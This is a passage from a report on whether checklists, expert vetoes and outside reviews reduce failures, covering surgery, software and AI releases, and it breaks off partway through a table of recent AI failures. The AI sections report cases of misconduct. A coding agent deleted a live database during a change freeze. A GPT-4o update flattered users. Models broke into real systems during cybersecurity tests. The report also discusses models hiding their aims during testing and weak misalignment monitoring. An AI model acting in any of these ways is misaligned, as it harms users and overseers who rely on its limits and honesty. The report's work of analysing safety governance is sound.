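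Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, many of them about clarifying responsibility and simplifying procedures. One was to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of trying to prove there were none. Lord Cullen, a judge who led several inquiries into British disasters, made a similar point. Human Factors 101 quotes him calling safety cases "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

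### What an outside reviewer can establish

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so it makes sense for someone else to examine it. The evaluation group METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the eight-claim argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

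The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July. But they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If the models are safe because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion will stop holding as the models improve, perhaps within a few months. A panel that had only voted "low risk" would have left out this reason.

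The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Reviewers can also help the public by reporting whether the unpublished evidence supports the same conclusion as the published evidence.

The review had serious limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could check whether the evidence supported the claims but had little means of finding evidence that Anthropic had overlooked. They weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. A reviewer's agreement is weak evidence if the reviewer would probably have agreed even if the risk were higher. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process,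 but another company might use these rights to suppress a more critical review.

An earlier review shows that a conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is bad. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. People therefore used the model for some time before there was a good published argument that this risk was very low.

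Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for two publications in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. This access lets readers rely on METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but they still can't check the argument themselves.

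Preparing for a review can be useful even before the reviewer starts work. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. While collecting records to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth case.

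METR's May and October reviews both came out after the models they covered were in use, so neither could block deployment. An organisation that wants outside review to stop a bad release has to schedule the review before the release and decide in advance what happens if the reviewer disagrees.

### A required floor with an expert veto

The arguments so far support using fixed requirements for known failures and experts for unknown ones. The simplest way to do this is to require a system to pass every required item and let certain experts veto its release even if it does. These experts can't release a system that has failed a required item, because that would need a waiver.

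This design allows for the finding that experts override formulas too often, because a mistaken veto can only hold up a sound update. How many such mistakes are acceptable depends on what they cost. Suppose a company releases 100 updates, of which 10 have a serious fault that the required tests miss. If the experts veto 8 of these 10 and also 18 of the 90 sound ones, most of their 26 vetoes will be wrong. The veto is still worth having if stopping a faulty update saves more than 2.25 times the cost of holding up a sound one (18 ÷ 8). For the refund assistant, the figures used earlier were $500,000 and $40,000, a ratio of 12.5.

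A company can make a veto less disruptive by turning it into a temporary hold. If an expert feels that something is off, the launch pauses for, say, three working days while the team must investigate. The expert writes down whatever prompted the feeling, however vague, and the team tries to turn it into a test. When the time is up, a senior official outside the launch team extends or ends the hold and records why. In April 2025, a hold like this would have given OpenAI's staff a few days to work out what "slightly off" meant. They might not have succeeded, since real users soon provided far more conversations than a few testers could. But anyone who guessed that the problem was flattery could have tested for it with an existing dataset.

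The experts need some protection, because someone whose promotion depends on the head of the product will hesitate to delay the product. Experts can also misuse a veto, for instance to block a design they dislike. The company should therefore keep a record of each expert's holds and of what the investigations found. After a few years, it would have evidence of how often the experts' unease was justified, which is missing from the GPT-4o case.

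Another design treats the experts' impressions as measurements and combines them by a fixed rule. Five testers each use the new model and rate it from 1 to 5 before they see the test scores or talk to each other. If two or more rate it below 3, the launch stops. Managers then can't decide on the day that good A/B results outweigh the testers' doubts. This fits the research on prediction quite well, because experts can supply useful observations even if they are poor at weighing them against other evidence. The company could find a sensible pass mark by having testers rate a few old versions without knowing which ones had caused trouble.

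For systems that could do very serious harm, a safety case can be a required item, as it already is for some models at Google DeepMind. The company can attach conditions to it, such as no unresolved hazards, a written answer to every objection from an outside reviewer, and an expiry date if the argument depends on the model's present limits. For a retailer's refund assistant, a one-page argument about the payment limits would be enough, rather than a 186-page safety case.

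The retailer might keep its required items as a minimum and also give the head of payment security, and two customer-service workers who spend a day using the assistant, the power to delay its launch for three days. Suppose the assistant passes every item, but on Friday one of the workers says that it "gives in too quickly". The team finds that the assistant refunds almost anyone who threatens to post a bad review. None of the 200 test messages contained such a threat. The team fixes the fault and adds 20 messages with these threats to the test, so the next assistant will have to resist them even if no reviewer suspects a problem.

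## Whether checklists reduce failures in medicine and software

Required items are worth the effort only if they prevent failures. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in operating theatres, where teams go through the same list thousands of times a year and the hospital soon learns which patients were harmed.

### Three studies of one surgical checklist

In 2008, the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a surgical checklist with 19 items. The team confirms them aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic ("sign-in"), before the first incision ("time-out") and before the patient leaves the room ("sign-out"). For example, they confirm the patient's identity, check that any antibiotics were given within the past hour, and count the sponges and needles.

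*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to New Delhi, before and after staff began using a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same comparison across Ontario, which had ordered its hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported a trial in two Norwegian hospitals in which specialties began using the checklist in random order.

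| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues | Haugen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after, no control group | Before and after, no control group | Random order of introduction |
| Sample | 7,688 patients, 8 hospitals | 215,711 operations, 101 hospitals | 5,295 operations, 2 hospitals |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after | 19.9% before, 12.4% after |
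| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after (could be chance) | 1.6% before, 1.0% after (could be chance) |
| Main weakness | Other changes that year could explain the result | Hospitals reported their own use of the list | Only five specialties, and a changing mix of operations |

The improvement in the first study varied a lot between hospitals. At one, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, mostly because far fewer patients had infected wounds. The share of patients there who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%. Doctors already knew that well-timed antibiotics prevent infections, so the checklist probably helped by getting staff to give them on time, when they had often given them too early or not at all.

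Another hospital's result is harder to explain, because complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though staff carried out all six tracked steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. The checklist also requires a short team briefing, which may have helped, but the researchers couldn't measure how often teams held one. People also tend to work more carefully when they know someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the result, but this is only partly reassuring, because staff without an observer could still know that their hospital was testing the checklist.

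### What happened when Ontario required a checklist

The Ontario results fit anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. They rule out the near-halving of deaths in the first study but not a modest benefit, so people who cite them as proof that surgical checklists don't work go too far. The drop in the death rate that Urbach and colleagues observed, 0.06 percentage points, would mean about 60 fewer deaths over the three months they studied. That would easily justify a minute or two per operation, but the drop could also be due to chance or to gradual improvement in surgery.

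Most of the Ontario operations were day surgery, and a fifth were on the eyes, so few of the patients were likely to die. This doesn't explain the whole result, because the death rate among patients who stayed in hospital also fell only slightly, from 1.71% to 1.58%.

The way hospitals adopted the list may matter more. In April 2010, 37 of the 101 hospitals introduced their lists, three months before the province started requiring hospitals to report their use. Nearly all ran an educational programme, but the province didn't require formal team training. In the first study, each hospital had volunteered, had a local leader, and learned from the researchers where its care was falling short before it started using the list. Three of the eight also had to change where they gave antibiotics. A hospital that only adds a form to each patient's file would skip most of this.

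Urbach and colleagues found that Ontario hospitals that adopted a checklist early did not improve more than those that waited, which suggests that enthusiasm is not the main cause of improvement.

Studies of voluntary programmes also disagree. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) followed 14 South Carolina hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and local adaptation. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% in those hospitals and rose slightly in the state's other hospitals. But hospitals that finish a demanding programme are probably better run than those that drop out or never join. In Michigan, Reames and colleagues (2015) compared hospitals in a voluntary surgical checklist programme with others and found no improvement.

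### The Norwegian trial

The Norwegian trial controls better for background trends. The researchers drew lots to decide the order in which five surgical specialties would start using the checklist, three to four weeks apart. This is called a stepped-wedge design. If complications were falling everywhere for some other reason, they should also have fallen in the specialties that had not yet started.

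People usually quote a fall in complications from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the 11.5% covers only operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. The rate for all operations after the checklist was introduced was 12.4%. An organisation deciding whether to require a checklist should use the 12.4% figure, since some of its own teams will skip parts too.

These figures also imply that complications followed about 15% of the 820 operations in which the team skipped some or all of the checklist, well below the original 19.9%. Partial use may have helped, or something else may have changed at the same time. For example, orthopaedic operations, which had far fewer complications than heart and chest surgery, made up 33% of the sample before the checklist and 55% of the operations with a completed checklist.

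After adjusting for specialty, age, urgency and other factors, Haugen and colleagues still found nearly twice the odds of a complication without the checklist. The trial is good evidence that a checklist can help in a rich country. But it covered only five specialties, and the researchers didn't calculate how much patients in the same specialty resemble each other, so the true range of uncertainty is wider than the published one.

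It is also unclear how the checklist achieved so much. *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, 2019), a later analysis of the trial, reported that the share of patients who got antibiotics before the incision rose only from 54.5% to 63.1%. That change is too small to explain by itself why infections fell by about half.

### What reviews add

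In *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery*, Abbott, Ahmad and colleagues (2018) combined 11 studies and found that patients treated with the checklist had about 25% lower odds of death and 27% lower odds of complications. Results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor prediction for any particular hospital. Pooling studies also makes the average more precise without correcting weaknesses in their designs.

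One of the 11 was their own study of 44,814 patients in 27 countries. Patients treated with the checklist had half the odds of dying but just as many complications. This is odd, because the checklist is supposed to save lives by preventing complications. The checklist could also help staff respond better to complications. A simpler explanation is that hospitals that routinely use checklists give better care in general, and Abbott and colleagues accept that this is possible.

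AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes a review of 25 studies that found the same pattern in several of them. There were fewer complications with the checklist in poorer settings, but no apparent benefit in developed countries. Poorer hospitals may have more to gain because staff there more often leave out basic steps. The exceptions are the Norwegian trial and the richer hospitals in the first WHO study, where complications fell from 10.3% to 7.1%.

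More recent reviews haven't settled the question. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) reached a favourable conclusion from 13 studies, none of them randomised. The evidence suggests, on balance, that the checklist prevents some harm when teams use it well, but probably reduces complications by less than the 36% that made it famous.

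### Ticked boxes and completed steps

Most hospitals know how often staff tick the checklist boxes, which can be very different from how often they do the steps. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared the electronic records of 45 operations in Copenhagen with video from the operating theatre.

| Part of the checklist | Items recorded as done | Items done on video |
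|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 80% | 40% |
| Time-out | 95% | 47% |
| Sign-out | 92% | 57% |
| Whole list | 89% | 47% |

The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked some of the missing items silently. But the list is partly meant to ensure that the whole team hears the answers. The staff had agreed to be filmed, so their usual performance may have been worse. Teams typically finished the eight-item time-out in about 40 seconds.

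Another hospital had almost the same gap. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) examined 212 operations on blood vessels. Staff recorded 95.5% of the time-out items as complete, but video showed that only 46.8% were. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out. Observers in Britain (*Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist*, 2013) and Colorado (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, 2015) also found that checklists were used less well than hospitals reported.

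*Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process* reports that observers at one hospital found staff nearly always carried out the time-out. It usually took less than a minute, but staff stopped ten of them because of a safety concern, so even a short check can be more than a formality.

Teams seem to skip the last part of the list most often. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* describes an Australian study in which teams used the checklist at the start of 99% of operations but at the end of only 2%. One suggested reason is that sign-out, the final check, isn't tied to a particular event the way the earlier check is tied to the first incision, and people leave at different times as an operation ends.

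This makes it hard to interpret Ontario's reports that hospitals used the list in at least 98% of operations. In an editorial covered by The Hospitalist in *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, questioned whether hospitals were really using the list. People who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada criticised the study's methods in a reply published by Longwoods, though they had a stake in the result.

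Poor use is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If using the list properly prevents 36% of complications, as in the first study, and Ontario's teams did so in half of their operations, complications should have fallen from 3.86% to about 3.2%. A study of this size would have detected that change. Either teams used the list properly even less often, the hospital records missed many complications, or the benefit was smaller than 36%.

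### Full and partial completion

The best-known comparison of full and partial checklist use comes from a Dutch hospital, where staff completed every item in only 39% of operations after the hospital made the checklist compulsory. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* reports that the odds of death were 0.44 times the earlier level when the team completed the list and 1.09 times when they completed part of it. Urbach and colleagues give these figures as 0.23 and 1.16, citing the same study. In both sets of figures, the odds of death fell only when the team completed the whole list.

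Patients whose teams half-finished the checklist probably differed from the others, so their outcomes don't show that a half-finished checklist is useless. A team rushing to stop a patient's bleeding has less time for a list than one replacing a hip, and the bleeding patient is more likely to die either way. Urbach and colleagues also quote odds of 1.57 for patients whose teams skipped the list entirely. Skipping a checklist can hardly make an operation that much more dangerous than it was before the checklist existed, so most of the difference must come from the patients or their hospital care.

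Armstrong (2022), in *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes*, found few studies of how teams complete the checklist and how this affects safety. It makes sense that doing the steps works better than only ticking the boxes, but nobody has measured the difference well.

### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

One of the best-known medical checklists is for inserting a central line, a tube (or catheter) that runs into a large vein. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006), by Pronovost and colleagues, reports on 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. Doctors had to wash their hands, cover the patient with sterile drapes, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove unneeded lines. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within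 18 months, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*

These were blocking items, because a nurse could stop the procedure if the doctor missed a step, except in an emergency. The programme also supplied carts with all the equipment, trained local leaders and sent each unit its infection rates, so the results don't show how much the list itself contributed. The programme also had no control group.

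England tried to repeat Michigan's success between 2009 and 2011 with the Matching Michigan programme. Bion and colleagues (2013) found that infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.5 per 1,000 catheter days, but concluded that most of the improvement was probably part of a wider trend, as English hospitals were already working hard to reduce infections. Units joined the programme in stages, and their infection rates didn't fall any faster after their staff had the training. Infections that patients already had when they reached intensive care also fell in parallel, and the programme could not have prevented those.

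The English result doesn't prove that the Michigan programme failed. Many English units may already have been using the same steps (a high q in the earlier formula), which would leave the programme little to add.

A later trial supports the Michigan approach. Marsteller and colleagues (2012) randomly chose which of 45 American intensive care units would start a similar programme first. Infections fell from 4.5 to 1.3 per 1,000 catheter days in those units, and from 2.7 to 2.2 in the units still waiting. The two groups had different starting rates, so part of the gap may be chance, but improvement that would have happened anyway can't easily explain all of it.

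### Checklists for emergencies

Surgical teams also use checklists for crises such as cardiac arrest or massive bleeding, which are rare enough that a doctor may not have handled one for years. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies. Each team had checklists for some emergencies and worked from memory in the others. The teams missed 6% of the lifesaving steps with checklists and 23% without them.

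This is one of the clearest results in the field, because the same teams worked under both conditions and the researchers could watch every step. But no patient's life was at stake, and in a real emergency staff may not think to pick up the list or may not find it. The trial also included only emergencies that the lists covered, so it didn't test what happens when a team follows the wrong list.

### Approval boards in software

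Many software companies require a change advisory board, or a manager outside the team, to approve each change to a live system. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group now part of Google, has surveyed software workers about this practice. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim describe four years of its surveys, which drew about 23,000 responses.

Respondents reported how often their team released changes, how long a finished change took to go live, and how quickly the team restored service after a failure. They also estimated the team's change failure rate, the share of changes that harmed the service and needed repair. Teams that needed outside approval did worse on the first three measures, and their failure rates were no lower. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes had no clear link with performance. Teams did better overall if they relied on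 peer review, in which another developer reads the change, or had no approval process.

Forsgren and colleagues concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process. DORA's 2019 report repeated the finding. Respondents from organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group, and the report again found no sign that such approval reduced failures.

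Surveys like these can't establish that the boards caused the poor performance. A company may create a board because its systems keep failing. Banks and government departments may have both more boards and older, more fragile software. The respondents also volunteered to take part and described their own teams, and some may not have known their team's failure rate.

The choice of measure can also make a board look worse than it is. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault. One team releases every change separately, so 2% of its releases fail. Another team has a board that meets monthly, so it releases 20 changes at a time. Even if the board catches half the faults, about 18% of these large releases will fail (1 − 0.99^20). The board has halved the number of faults that reach customers, but if the team counts each release as one change, its failure rate is nine times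 as high. (These numbers are invented.)

Still, the findings should worry anyone who relies on a board. Across many organisations, DORA looked for a safety benefit and didn't find one, but it did find clear delays. A plausible reason for the lack of benefit is that board members usually read a summary of the change, which seldom reveals a mistake in the code. The delays also encourage teams to put more into each release, which makes it harder to find the change that caused a fault.

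### Automated tests that block a release

An automated test checks the software itself, usually within minutes and on every change. If the release system requires the test to pass, nobody can tick the box without running it. This removes most of the gap seen in the hospital videos between the steps staff recorded and the steps they completed.

DORA found that teams with automated testing and related practices tended to have lower failure rates and faster releases. Automated tests were linked to better performance when developers wrote and maintained them, but not when a separate testing department or a contractor did. Perhaps this is because developers who write tests also design software that is easier to test. This evidence comes from the same surveys, so it has the same problems with cause and effect. The case for automated tests is stronger mainly because it is easy to see how they work.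 A team can plant a fault and see whether the test stops it, which is much harder to do with a board.

Automated gates can fail too. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike checked such updates automatically, but a bug in the checking software let this one through, and the company sent it to customers everywhere at once. It later promised to release such updates in stages, which limits the damage from faults that tests miss.

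### Which findings carry over to AI releases

The medical evidence applies best to the parts of an AI release that resemble routine surgery, where the steps are familiar and people know what goes wrong when they are skipped. These include setting the retailer's refund cap and naming someone to answer alarms. A team may forget such steps or run out of time, as hospital staff did with antibiotics, and a checklist can help.

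Arriaga's result probably applies to the refund assistant's rollback procedure, which staff will also use rarely and under stress. The retailer could test this cheaply by giving staff the same simulated failure and having some follow the written procedure while others work from memory.

Staff at AI companies will probably also tick items they haven't done, because this habit comes from how busy people fill in forms. Researchers have found it in several hospitals, and Degani and Wiener saw pilots give the right answers without looking at the controls. The risk is greatest for items such as "the team has considered misuse", which leave no trace if nobody does them. To find out whether its checklist works, an organisation should therefore compare the ticked items for a sample of releases with the logs. It should also tie each item to an event that nobody can miss. Checks after launch have the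 same problem as the surgical sign-out, so they need a fixed date and some consequence for missing it.

The size of the medical benefit is not a reliable estimate of the benefit to an AI company. The first eight hospitals had complications in 11% of patients, and cheap remedies existed for some of the most common ones. An AI company's failures may be rarer or harder to prevent.

Surgeons also know most of what can go wrong, because they have operated on similar bodies for generations. Many AI failures are new, and OpenAI would have missed the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update even if it had followed its list perfectly. A catheter checklist works because doctors know that clean skin prevents infection. For some of the worst possible AI failures, such as a model hiding its aims during testing, nobody has yet found a preventive step that works reliably.

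The DORA findings apply fairly well to a committee that spends ten minutes on a summary of a chatbot update, but they are weaker evidence against an outside group that spends weeks testing a frontier model. They are also based on failures that teams can usually repair by restoring the old version. A developer can't retrieve a dangerous model's weights after publishing them, so a delay that would be wasteful for an ordinary software update may be well worth it.

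One part of the surgical checklist might help even with new failures. Before the incision, the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each state their concerns about the patient, which don't have to come from a list. No study has isolated the effect of this step, but it takes little time, so the retailer could require each person at the launch meeting to name the failure that worries them most.

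## Whether checklists reduce AI incidents

No published study appears to have compared how often AI releases with and without a required checklist item later caused harm. The closest evidence comes from two studies of medical devices, a few company surveys, and research on whether people follow their checklists.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a detailed procedure for outsiders to assess how an organisation develops an AI system, and tried it on two real systems. They assumed that a better process produces better results because that premise is widely accepted. They didn't test it, which they wrote would require studying many systems in different fields over a long period.

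### Recalls of medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than a thousand AI devices, most of which help radiologists read scans. The main route to clearance requires only "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). A study of how well the device works in clinical use is usually an optional item. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found that manufacturers had reported a clinical study for half of the devices and stated for another quarter that they had done none.

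*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to recall records and found that 60 had been recalled. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for devices with it, after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period.

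A follow-up accounted for more factors and found a weaker link. The table gives results from *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The last column gives the estimate for one typical kind of device, a radiology product that combines software with hardware and has no reported safety problems.

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated chance of recall within a year |
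|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% |

Before adjustment, devices with a study were recalled at a third of the rate of devices without one. After adjustment, their risk is only a quarter lower, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely (1.2% to 13% with a study, 1.6% to 17% without). Hardware may explain some of the difference, since manufacturers recalled 12% of products that included hardware but only 2% of purely software products.

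If the link is causal, the FDA would have prevented about 11 of the 43 recalls by requiring a study for the 218 devices that had none. That figure is based on the raw rates; based on the adjusted estimate, it is about 4.

The link may not be causal, because a manufacturer that pays for an optional study may also be more careful in other ways. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, since a company that monitors its device closely may recall it for a fault that another company would miss. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors push these companies to launch too early. Public companies probably also have more customers, so more people could discover a fault.

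Both studies compared manufacturers that had made different choices, so neither tested the effect of a requirement. Lee and colleagues propose clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. If the FDA introduced such a rule, comparing devices cleared before and after the change would provide much better evidence.

### What company surveys claim

Two consulting firms have published surveys that seem to answer whether checklists reduce AI incidents. EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. EY writes that companies with measures such as real-time monitoring and oversight committees are "seeing far fewer risks". But the executives were describing their own companies, and 99% of the companies reported losses from AI risks, whatever measures they had. On average, only 12% of executives correctly identified the right controls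 for five AI risks, so they may not be good judges of which controls work.

Infosys' *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era* is based on a survey of 1,500 executives in spring 2025. Infosys scored their companies on its own scale of good practice, and it sells advice on how to become a "leader" on that scale. It reports that leaders had 39% lower costs per incident than companies with lower scores. Only 25 companies were leaders, so a few unusual ones could account for the difference.

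In the same survey, however, companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had 16% higher losses than companies with smaller teams, and higher-scoring companies tended to report more types of incident. Infosys suggests that larger teams oversee more projects and detect more problems. This is plausible, but it means a company's reported incidents depend partly on how hard it looks for them.

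The surveyed companies put 25% of their AI spending into responsible-AI work, and their losses from AI incidents equaled 8% of their AI spending. To pay for itself through avoided losses alone, the work would have to prevent about three times the losses that still occur. It could still be worthwhile if it protects customers or the company's reputation, which these figures don't include.

### What checklists change before release

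A checklist can prevent incidents only if it changes what people do, and there is a little more evidence on whether checklists do this. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes research with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The researchers interviewed some of the practitioners, then ran workshops in which practitioners criticised and revised a draft checklist for finding unfair treatment of different groups.

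Most fairness work at these companies depended on a few committed individuals. One participant described having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel" because the process had no point at which anyone was supposed to raise a concern. Others feared that delaying a launch would hurt their careers. Participants thought a checklist would make it normal to raise problems and would protect time for the work, since busy teams drop unofficial tasks first. These are good reasons to make an item required, because the same individuals would have to argue for an optional one each time.

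The participants also worried that teams would tick boxes without thinking, or game any numerical target. Madaio and colleagues therefore left out pass marks. They ask teams to "scrutinize" a plan or to define their own fairness criteria. This may lead to better discussions, but a team could complete every item and still release an unfair system. The study recorded what practitioners expected a checklist to do, but didn't measure whether products became fairer. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later paper by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, warns that general-purpose checklists can be not specific enough for teams to use, which suggests that companies need to adapt them.

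NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, offers a rare before-and-after comparison. In 2019, it began requiring authors to complete a checklist about whether others could reproduce their results. Pineau and colleagues, who ran the programme, reported in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2021) that about three-quarters of accepted papers came with code that year, up from about half in 2018. But the conference also adopted a policy encouraging authors to share code, so the checklist may have contributed little. Shared code lets others check a result, but the result may still be wrong.

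### Whether developers do what they promised

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

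A zero means that a company didn't publish enough, but it may still have acted. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and most of the commitments didn't require them to publish anything. Wang and colleagues also point out that nobody can tell whether the companies did anything they wouldn't have done without the commitments. This is q in the earlier formula, and it can't be inferred from a high score.

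Public documents on image and video generators have the same limitation. *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked the documents for 14 popular generators and found that only those for OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety. Grok Imagine and Midjourney had no public model card. Their developers may still have tested for this risk, but outsiders can't include those tests in a study.

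An auditor also has to know which commitments were in force when a company released a model. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of developers' safety frameworks. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and did not mention 30% even vaguely. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. These figures exclude Anthropic's recent revisions, for which the company published marked-up copies showing every change. Zhu used an AI model for the first round of classification, and no second person independently checked the results.

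Outside reviewers generally find the frameworks hard to enforce. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes them as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Mistral, a French developer, objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, whose customers can add their own controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain and notes that outsiders have rarely checked compliance. A study that used these frameworks to explain incidents would therefore have poor information about which requirements each company had met.

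### Why incident databases can't settle the question

The consulting firm BCG reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms, recorded 51% more incidents in 2025 than in 2024. Nobody knows how many AI systems were in use or how many new ones companies released, so the increase doesn't show whether AI became more dangerous. The number of incidents per release would have fallen by about a quarter if releases doubled, but risen by about a quarter if releases grew by only 20%.

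*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that the databases also define incidents differently. If a customer talks the refund assistant into promising £5,000 and the payment system rejects the payment, the AI Incident Database could include this as a near harm, but the OECD's definition requires actual harm. There is also no agreement on whether 400 refunds wrongly refused by the assistant count as one incident or 400. AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses, although other high-risk industries routinely collect these reports.

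*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from the database and found that journalists, users, researchers and other outsiders had discovered 95% of them. Faults that a company finds and fixes quietly will usually not appear there, so the database probably omits many cases in which safeguards worked.

Mumtaz and colleagues also report that companies followed the EU AI Act's monitoring rule, at least partly, in 87.5% of the incidents they detected themselves, compared with 5.3% of those detected by outsiders. Much of this apparent advantage for internal monitoring follows from the definition, because the researchers used the way an incident was detected as part of their evidence of monitoring. Only 24 of the 480 incidents were detected internally, and all 480 happened before the EU rule was in force. The study also has no comparison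 with systems that didn't fail.

Even with a complete database, a good checklist could look harmful, because riskier systems get longer lists. Suppose a company requires 20 items for its high-risk systems and 5 for the rest. The longer list reduces the share of high-risk systems that cause an incident from 10% to 6%, while 1% of the other systems cause one. The longer list has then prevented 40% of incidents among high-risk systems, but a comparison of the two groups would still show an incident rate six times as high for the systems with the longer list.

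### Six recent failures

Published accounts of individual failures can at least show how a checklist fell short. The table sorts six cases by whether a relevant checklist item existed and, if so, what happened to it.

| Case | What went wrong | What happened to the item |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent, July 2025 | It deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes | No item kept the agent's development work away from live data |
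| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | ChatGPT flattered its users | The hands-on tests that gave a warning were optional |
| Claude, August and September 2025 | Three bugs made some answers worse for weeks | The model passed its checks |
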